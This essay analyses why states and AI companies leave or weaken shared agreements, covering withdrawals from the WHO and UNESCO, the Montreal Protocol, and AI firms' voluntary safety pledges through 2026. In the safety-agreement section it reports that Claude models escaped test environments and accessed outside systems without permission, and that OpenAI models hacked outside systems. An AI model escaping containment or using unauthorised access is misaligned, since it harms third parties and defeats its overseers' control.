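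Some threats to leave have worked. In 2018, the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries, because it objected to what the United States paid compared with China. The members agreed to better terms, and the United States cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended. Trump also threatened to leave NATO that year, after which other members moved faster towards spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. The effect of the NATO threat is less clear, because members had already agreed to that target in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea.

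About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1983, rejoined in 2003, left in 2018 and came back in 2023. In 2025 it announced it would leave again at the end of 2026. It attributed its returns partly to improvements in how UNESCO was run, and in 2023 it also wanted to limit China's influence there. Exit seems to have contributed to some reforms, though von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that exit alone rarely leads to fundamental ones.

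### What happens to the organisation

One state's departure does not usually lead many others to leave, although a powerful state's exit makes others more likely to follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. They may have been following Britain's example or may have shared its complaints. Canada left several bodies in the early 2010s because its government was cutting spending.

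In their 2024 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 to find out whether withdrawals caused them to cease functioning. Of these, 136 ceased to function, but the departure of an average member made no significant difference to the risk. The risk was about five times higher in the year after a founding member announced that it was leaving. They suggest that founders give an organisation legitimacy and a sense of purpose that later members find hard to replace.

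The withdrawal of a powerful state, by contrast, was associated with a lower risk of collapse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such departures may prompt reforms or leave behind members who agree more with one another. The estimate is so extreme that probably no organisation in the data collapsed in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. That is reassuring, but it does not show that these departures help. Both results also depend on few cases, since a withdrawal preceded only about 7 per cent of the collapses, or roughly ten.

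Survival is a low standard. The study counts an organisation as surviving if it keeps a secretariat and at least three members and meets once in ten years. An organisation could lose most of its budget and still meet that standard.

### The United States and the World Health Organization

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). He had given notice in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. This time the notice ran its full year, and the United States left in January 2026. In the order, Trump criticised the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and the size of American payments compared with China's.

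The United States gave the WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the organization's income. Most of that was voluntary, so the government could have cut its payments sharply without leaving. Withdrawing also ended its obligation to pay dues and its right to vote.

The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and set out to shrink its staff by nearly a quarter. The American withdrawal was a major reason, though other governments were cutting aid too.

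Other members replaced some of the money. In May 2025 they raised their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, which the WHO expected to bring in another $90 million a year. China promised $500 million over five years. Together these come to about $190 million a year, less than a third of the roughly $640 million the United States had been giving, although other donors pledged smaller sums. The increase in dues was part of a 2022 plan, so it was not purely a response to the American exit.

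The threat did not produce a settlement like the one at the Universal Postal Union. Shortly after signing the order, Trump said he might consider rejoining if the WHO cleaned itself up. The organisation cut its senior management as money ran short, but no agreement on dues or reform stopped the withdrawal.

Clark and colleagues' game suggests that the WHO would make concessions, since it needed the United States and the United States could leave. One possible reason it didn't is that the WHO is not a single actor. Its secretariat depends on American money but cannot change the dues or the rules by itself, and the other governments may have thought the concessions too great. Leaving may also have been worth more to the administration than any reform it was likely to win. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that politicians sometimes talk of withdrawal to please voters at home. If a leader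 gains from the act of leaving, other members can do little to match that gain.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see one possible benefit for the members that stayed. In May 2025 they adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, which might not have been possible with the United States at the table. This is hard to judge, because the United States had taken part in most of the three years of negotiations and stopped only in the last few months. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also expect the loss of American contributions to reduce the WHO's knowledge and programmes.

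### Why members might want to close the exits

An exit option can also hurt the member that holds it. In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) considers a federation whose governments obey common rules, such as keeping trade free, because they fear retaliation. Retaliation is costly for everyone, so a member with an exit option may leave rather than endure it.

Suppose belonging to the federation is worth 100 to each member in normal times, but only 60 when a round of retaliation begins. An exit option worth 50 changes nothing, because no member would leave even during retaliation. If leaving is worth 70, the members have to soften the retaliation so that staying is always worth at least 70. Milder retaliation deters less cheating, so the federation may be worth only 90 in normal times.

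If leaving is worth 85, there may be no punishment mild enough to keep the members and harsh enough to make them obey. If there is none, the federation breaks up and each member gets 85 instead of the 100 they could have had without the option to leave. That option makes them better off only if leaving is worth more than 100.

Bednar concludes that members with moderately good exit options should agree in advance to make leaving as hard as possible. The laboratory groups that voted to abolish private solutions made a similar choice. But every member in her model has the same exit option. If only one member can leave, it may gain more from threatening to leave than it loses from weaker rules, and it has less reason to give up that threat.

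### Reputation, notice and trade

Leaving can harm a state even when no treaty penalises it. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) argues that a state that withdraws looks less reliable to investors and other governments. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2024 article cites a study by Bakaki and Böhmelt in which states that left economic organisations were less likely to sign bilateral trade agreements the following year. It also cites a study by Peinhardt and Wellhausen, which found that states leaving investment treaties kept most or all of their legal protections because other treaties overlapped with the ones they left. So a state loses less by leaving when the same benefits are available elsewhere.

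Most organisations also require six months' to a year's notice. The departing state is supposed to keep paying during this time, and other members can use it to negotiate. The notice period gave the Universal Postal Union time to reach a deal in 2018 and 2019, and it let a new American president reverse the first withdrawal from the WHO. A notice period does much less to keep a state that is determined to leave. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed, but it left in 2026 owing about $260 million in dues.

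The Montreal Protocol of 1987 imposed a stronger penalty. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. A country that refused would still benefit from the ozone layer the others protected, and it could take over the CFC business they gave up. Members could not withhold the ozone layer's protection from such a country, but they could restrict its trade. The protocol banned members from trading CFCs with non-members and provided for bans on products containing CFCs. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by showing that they complied with the protocol anyway.

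The penalty grows as more countries join. Suppose a country earns 20 a year by exporting refrigerators equally to ten trading partners, and giving up CFCs would cost it 8. If three of the partners are members, staying out costs it only 6 in lost sales, so it stays out. If five are members, it would lose 10, so it joins. It then closes its own market to the remaining outsiders, which gives them another reason to join. Once most of its partners are members, it would also lose more by leaving than it would save.

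Trade restrictions work this way only if enough countries join at the start. The protocol therefore could not take effect until at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This minimum participation rule protected early members from bearing the costs while their competitors stayed outside. It also gave large consumers leverage, since any group of countries with more than a third of consumption could have stopped the treaty from taking effect. Such a rule keeps countries in afterwards only if the treaty also lapses when membership falls below the minimum.

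Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. The trade restrictions were probably one reason. Poorer countries also had longer to comply, and from 1990 a fund supported by richer countries paid many of their costs. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, which made compliance cheaper. A country could withdraw on a year's notice after four years of being bound by the protocol's limits, but by then it would have had few export markets for its refrigerators if it left.

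## 2023 to 2026: AI companies and voluntary safety agreements

Most of the safety agreements that AI companies have signed since 2023 carry no penalty and require no notice, so a company can stop complying whenever it likes. By contrast, a country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost export markets. If wealthy members abandon shared efforts whenever leaving is easy, AI companies can be expected to abandon these agreements. But they cannot buy a private version of most of what the agreements protect, so they have a reason to stay that the Tamil farmer with a well did not have.

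### What AI companies share

The most important thing AI companies share is a low risk of catastrophe. If one company's model helped someone make a biological weapon, or escaped its developers' control, the harm could reach every other company's staff and customers. The companies also share the public's trust, so an accident at one may lead voters to demand limits on all of them. They also benefit from shared knowledge of hazards.

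Upkeep means testing models, reporting incidents and holding back models that are too dangerous. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Such reports help rivals make their tests safer but embarrass the company that publishes them. Holding back a model can hurt a company much more, because a rival may win the customers that the model would have attracted.

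A rich company can hire evaluators, guard its computers and write its own standards. These measures make its own models safer, but not anyone else's. Suppose each of five companies has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent. A company that made its own models perfectly safe would reduce this only to 3.9 per cent. If all five halved their risk, it would fall to 2.5 per cent.

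Money protects a company's reputation better than it protects the company from new regulation. A company known for careful testing may keep its customers after a rival's accident, but it would still have to obey any new law that followed.

A company that drops its safety promises free-rides on whatever care other companies still take. Its exit option is the money it can make by testing less or releasing models sooner.

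### Commitments in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine the terms in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set no penalties and no system for checking compliance.

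The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than any then available. Read literally, this meant a company slightly behind the leader could sign and release its next model without the promises applying to it. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

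At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company was to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Keeping this promise could be very expensive, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. At least 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

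### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is voluntary, but it is based on a law, the AI Act. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. More than 20 companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

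Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the ones on transparency and copyright, and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would still have to obey the Act and might face closer scrutiny.

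Meta had turned down one way of meeting its legal duties, but it was still bound by them. To escape them, it would have had to keep its models out of Europe. A refusal to sign is also a poor measure of a company's attitude to safety when the disputed chapters concern other matters, as they did in xAI's case.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor and to have independent board members oversee the whole system. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution"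 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have been the Accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a White House state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Fourteen months after refusing the European code, Meta had helped write an agreement with no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

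The six companies accepted some deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards were due a month later, when each company also aimed to have its board committee meet. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Because each company will hire its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy.

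On 9 November, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that no state or company can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. Developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments and companies agreed to share information about serious incidents. The signers set no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

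Published lists of the signers differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither list.

| Agreement | Companies that signed | Large companies that did not | Terms for leaving | Penalties |
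|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16, including Apple, which joined in 2024 | xAI | None; meant to last until regulation replaced them | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20, including four that joined later | Apple | None; each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than 20 at first; xAI signed one chapter | Meta, Nvidia | The AI Act still applies to a company that leaves | Fines under the Act, whether or not a company signed |
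| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Amazon, Microsoft | None announced | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

None of the four agreements without legal backing has the notice period or minimum membership rule found in some treaties. A company can leave without announcing it, so outsiders may find out only when they notice that it has stopped testing or reporting.

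### Do the richest companies stay out?

The signatures of eight large American companies give a rough answer.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code, summer 2025 | Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
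| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |

These companies generally join voluntary safety agreements. All eight signed at least two in full, and the two that signed all of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are wealthy. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu.

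The source of a company's wealth may matter more than the amount, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from AI models, so a collapse of public trust in AI could ruin them. Amazon and Meta have better outside options, since Amazon could still sell groceries and Meta could still sell advertisements, and both signed fewer agreements than Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google and Microsoft also have large businesses outside AI and signed four each, while Nvidia signed only three although its recent growth has come from selling chips for AI.

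Eight companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Some companies that did not sign an agreement may not have been invited. Others may have signed or avoided one because they wanted good relations with the government that sponsored it.

Much smaller companies, including Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris Call. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which also has far less money than Google or Meta, signed none of the five agreements, although it joined a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024. Small developers can therefore also decline to sign, and a capable model from one of them would endanger everyone else as much as one from a large company.

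### Who kept their promises

A company gives up little by signing a safety agreement if it does not do what it promised. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 specific actions, such as having outsiders test a model or offering rewards for finding security flaws. They searched the 16 companies' own public disclosures up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each action. A company got one point for each action it had documented and none for the others.

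The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The top six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, each with at least 60 per cent. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Four of the top six companies were among the world's richest, which does not fit the idea that wealthy companies sign and then do nothing. Apple, which came last, was also among the richest. The leading companies built the most powerful models, so the commitments were more relevant to their work, and large companies can more easily pay people to document what they do. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments were a poor fit for companies that mostly did not develop models.

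The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Stolen weights can be worth a great deal to a competitor, so companies have reason to protect them even without a promise. They probably do more than the scores suggest but keep the details secret from thieves, so the scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

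The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. To make future promises easier to check, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report soon after signing, for example within six months, explaining what they have done and what they changed as a result.

### A model of small groups and shared disasters

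In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) simulated a population of 100 AI researchers to study when people follow safety norms that nobody enforces. The simulated researchers work in groups, and each has the same resources and chooses whether to follow the norm, which uses up a fraction of those resources. A group avoids disaster if enough of its members follow the norm. Otherwise, every member may lose some or all of what they have, including those who followed it. Over time, the simulated researchers tend to copy whoever is doing better, though they sometimes choose at random.

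Suppose each member has 100 units, must give up 5 to follow the norm, and loses an average of 50 if the group fails. Following the norm benefits a member only if it prevents the group from failing, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 10 per cent (5 divided by 50).

LaCroix and Mohseni found that smaller groups cooperate more easily, because a norm can spread in them from a smaller share of followers. In a group of four that needs two people to follow the norm, a member is decisive if exactly one of the other three follows it. When groups form at random, the chance of this reaches 10 per cent once about 4 per cent of the population follows the norm, and the norm tends to spread from there. In a group of 20 that needs ten, about 35 per cent of the population must follow the norm before a member has the same chance of being decisive. Cooperation was also more likely when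 the norm cost less, when members thought disaster more likely or more harmful, and when fewer of them had to take part.

They therefore recommend starting with modest agreements in small, voluntary groups. They also warn against combining many demands in one document, because people who object to one part may reject the whole. The European code partly avoided this problem by having separate chapters, which let xAI accept the safety rules without the copyright rules.

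On this reasoning, the six companies in the White House Accord should find it easier to cooperate than the 20 that signed in Seoul. But in the model, a group that follows the norm is safe whatever the others do, whereas six AI companies that kept all their promises could still suffer from a disaster caused by a seventh.

The model also has no exit option. Everyone loses the same amount if the group fails, and nobody can buy protection. If one member of the group of four could shield itself and expected to lose only 10 units instead of 50, it would need at least a 50 per cent chance of being decisive to justify contributing. If the other three all follow the norm with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 44 per cent, so the shielded member would never contribute. No AI company can buy this much protection from a catastrophe, but a company with a large business outside AI might have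 comparable protection from a loss of public trust.

### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster that would destroy that developer's winnings.

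Suppose the prize is worth 100, skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, and an unsafe winner has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The model compares developers' earnings over the same length of time. Ignoring the small costs and earnings along the way, two safe developers get 50 each. Two unsafe ones get 37.5 each, because they finish faster but lose everything half the time. If only one is unsafe, it gets 75 and the safe one gets almost nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

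At this speed, the conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the developers together gain more from speed than they lose in disasters, and above it, safe development tends to spread without any agreement.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to take precautions. Either can refuse without punishment, but most developers willing to make the promise will also race if the other refuses. In the example, a developer gets 37.5 by refusing and 50 from a kept promise, so signing is the better choice. A developer that signs and then cheats would get 75 if nobody punished it. Han and colleagues therefore let the other developer, or an outside institution, slow the cheat down. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the developer that imposes it slows from 1 to 0.7 and wins the race.

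With such penalties, voluntary promises produced good results for society in every kind of short race that Han and colleagues considered. Punishing all unsafe development did worse when the risk was low, because it also discouraged risks worth taking. This argument for letting developers refuse depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, fewer risks would be worth taking and a refusal would do more damage.

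The two developers in this model also have the same abilities and the same option to refuse. Suppose instead that one is far enough ahead to win the whole prize whenever both make the same choice. It would get 75 if both raced and 100 if both took precautions, so it would gain by signing. The other would get nothing either way, and would have no reason to keep a promise unless the leader offered it a share of the prize or a penalty deterred it from cheating. The trailing developer would therefore be harder to bring into an agreement than the leader.

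The actual agreements lack the penalties that the result depends on. The Accord's signers can publicly criticise one another, but the agreement gives them no way to slow down a company that breaks its commitments.

### Rewriting a promise instead of leaving

A company can also remain a signer of an agreement while weakening its own safety policy. This is a form of exit from restraint that would not show up in a count of signers. It is especially easy under the Seoul commitments, because each company sets the thresholds that bind it.

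In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and releases risky models. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that its own precautions do less good when a similar danger already exists. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

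In Han and colleagues' model, some developers take precautions only if their rival also takes them. This helps to sustain cooperation because the rival gains less by refusing. OpenAI's clause resembles this strategy, but it does not depend on an agreement with a particular rival. With many developers in the race, the least careful one could give all the others a reason to lower their standards. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its conditions had been met.

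Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped the unconditional promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The revised policy separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from stronger ones that it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant.

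Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Its situation resembles that of the safe developer in the race, which gets almost nothing while its unsafe rival wins. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead.

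Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A promise to pause also matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can drop that promise once competition becomes intense, rivals and governments have less reason to rely on its next one.

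The argument about careless rivals may still be correct. A company's pause does little good if others quickly build the same model, but it does more if it persuades others to stop or gives governments time to act. Anthropic and its critics disagree partly about how likely those responses are, and no company has paused long enough to test this.

Since January 2026, a California law has let the state fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Developers can still change a framework, including by withdrawing a promise, if they publish the new version and their reasons.

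### Low costs of leaving and large stakes

The main reason to expect wealthy companies to abandon joint safety efforts is that they would lose little by leaving. They have their own evaluators and security teams, and nobody can stop them from benefiting from other companies' precautions. They can also choose between agreements. Meta rejected a European code backed by fines, then joined an American agreement that its own chief executive had reportedly drafted. A government that wants these companies to sign has to offer terms they will accept, much as the small farmers had to offer the large farmer a lower levy.

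However, these companies could lose far more wealth in a disaster than a small developer could. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI said it would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. Mancur Olson would have expected companies with such large stakes to do much of the safety work even if others did none. The biggest companies do pay for some joint work. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic partners announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

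That sum was tiny for companies of this size. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, put the leading technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Like Olson's large member, large companies may pay for most of the shared safety work and still provide much less of it than everyone would benefit from.

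Having a lot to lose also does not guarantee that a company will be careful. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even a company that loses everything in a catastrophe bears only part of the total harm, while it keeps most of the profit from releasing a model early.

So far, the largest companies have mostly signed the agreements, and they have done better than most others at documenting what they promised. When they have pulled back, they have usually declined terms they disliked or rewritten their own policies. The evidence is weakest on restraint, the most expensive kind of upkeep. Outsiders can count published tests and incident reports, but they rarely learn when a company held back a dangerous model or should have and did not.

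## 2023 to 2026: AI companies and the threat to leave a jurisdiction

A company can simply drop a voluntary agreement, but to escape a law it has to move, stop selling in the place that passed it, or persuade a higher government to overrule it. Since 2023, AI companies have warned that they might leave, kept products out of Europe, and lobbied the US federal government to override state laws. No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters to avoid an AI safety law, but governments may have softened some laws to prevent such moves.

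### Rules for residents and rules for sellers

How easily a company can escape a rule depends on whom the rule covers. If it covers only companies based in a state, a company can move to another state and keep selling to the same customers. If it covers everyone who sells in the state, the company can escape only by giving up that market.

Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 a year, 15 of it from customers in its home state. A new safety rule would cost it 8 a year, and moving its headquarters would cost the equivalent of 5 a year.

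| Company's choice | Annual cost if the rule covers companies based there | Annual cost if the rule covers everyone who sells there |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 8 | 8 |
| Move but keep selling there | 5 | 13 |
| Stop selling there but stay | 23 | 15 |

The company would move to avoid a rule that applied to residents, but it would comply with a rule that applied to sellers. It would stop selling in the market only if its profit there were less than 8, so a jurisdiction with a large market can impose costlier rules than one with a small market.

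When rules apply only to companies based in a jurisdiction, governments can end up competing to attract companies by weakening those rules. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rate that its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limit on interest rates, and Citibank moved its credit-card business there from New York in 1981. But companies don't always leave because of strict rules. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) found little evidence that pollution rules had driven factories away, partly because compliance was a small share of most companies' costs.

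The law professor Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that strict rules can also spread. Companies cannot move the European Union's consumers elsewhere, so they follow its rules to sell to them. If making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, they then follow those rules everywhere. In the example, suppose that complying only for customers in the home state would cost 2, plus the cost of maintaining a separate version for them. If the separate version costs 3, the total is 5, which is less than the 8 needed to follow the rule everywhere. The company will make the separate version, and customers elsewhere will see no change. If the separate version costs 10, the total is 12, so the company will follow the rule everywhere.

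Apple put the charging socket that the EU required on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, but when the EU made it allow rival app stores in 2024, it allowed them only in the EU.

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Bradford's argument probably fits rules on safety testing better than rules on data or features, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. A safety test done for Europe therefore also benefits everyone else, while the developer can switch off a feature country by country.

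When a company leaves a market, its model can also still be dangerous there. If a company withheld a model from Europe, someone elsewhere could still use it to attack European hospitals. The EU would then have less influence over the company but would face much the same risk.

### Two days in May 2023

On 24 May 2023, while visiting Europe as the EU was drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply, but that if it could not, "we will cease operations" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for industry, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in the European Parliament, told Reuters that he did not expect the law to be diluted any time soon, according to Daily Sabah. On 26 May, Altman wrote that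 OpenAI had no plans to leave.

The Parliament's text did contain changes that OpenAI wanted, but the company had asked for them long before. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission records to trace these requests to 2022. In June of that year, OpenAI's staff told officials they were worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. In a seven-page paper sent to officials in September, the company objected to an amendment that would have classed systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.

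The Parliament approved its text on 14 June 2023 without that amendment. The text gave developers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. The Act also gained an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions. An analyst at the campaign group Access Now thought this exemption came very close to what OpenAI had requested.

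Altman's threat probably had little to do with this. Lawmakers had reached common ground on the draft in May, before he spoke. Perrigo reports that OpenAI used the documents to explain its safety measures and propose changes, and mentions no threat to leave. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI achieved by itself. OpenAI stayed in Europe and later signed the EU's code of practice.

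### Models that Meta kept out of Europe

Meta went beyond a threat in July 2024, when it announced that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle video, sound, images and text, from the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). European companies would not be allowed to use the model, even though Meta was releasing it for others to download and build on. Companies elsewhere might also be unable to sell Europeans products that contained it. Meta still planned to offer Europeans a larger text-only model.

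The dispute was about the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Meta wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had sent more than two billion notifications telling users in the EU how to opt out. In June 2024, regulators told Meta to pause the training. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, which had almost the same law. A company representative told Axios that European regulators took much longer to interpret the law than those elsewhere. If that was the real reason, faster answers might have brought the model to Europe without weakening the law.

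In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion clarifying when developers may train models on personal data. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after revising its notices and making it easier to object. It is unclear whether withholding the model led the regulators to act sooner, since they would have had to settle the dispute over training anyway.

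Meta's newer products have reached Europe sooner. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can browse the web, manage email and book appointments, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December, three months after the American one.

A threat to withhold one product is more credible than a threat to leave altogether, because the company can keep selling its other products and can change its mind later. In the exit and voice game, a complaint works only if the person making it would really leave. Meta showed that it would forgo some European customers, whereas OpenAI withdrew its threat within two days.

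### California's two safety bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

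Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill also covered developers based elsewhere that did business in the state. His point about the text was good, though a state may find it harder to inspect or sue a company with no offices there. Some founders might also have left, or never come, because they disliked the state's general attitude to their industry.

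Anthropic sought changes to the bill without threatening to leave. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before a model had done any harm, and they did both. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although he had announced a month earlier that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. He gave a California law on schools and gender identity as his reason.

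Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of losing them may have influenced him, as may pressure from members of Congress and investors, or he may have vetoed the bill for the reason he gave.

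Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. It also makes them report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all still based in California when the law took effect in January 2026.

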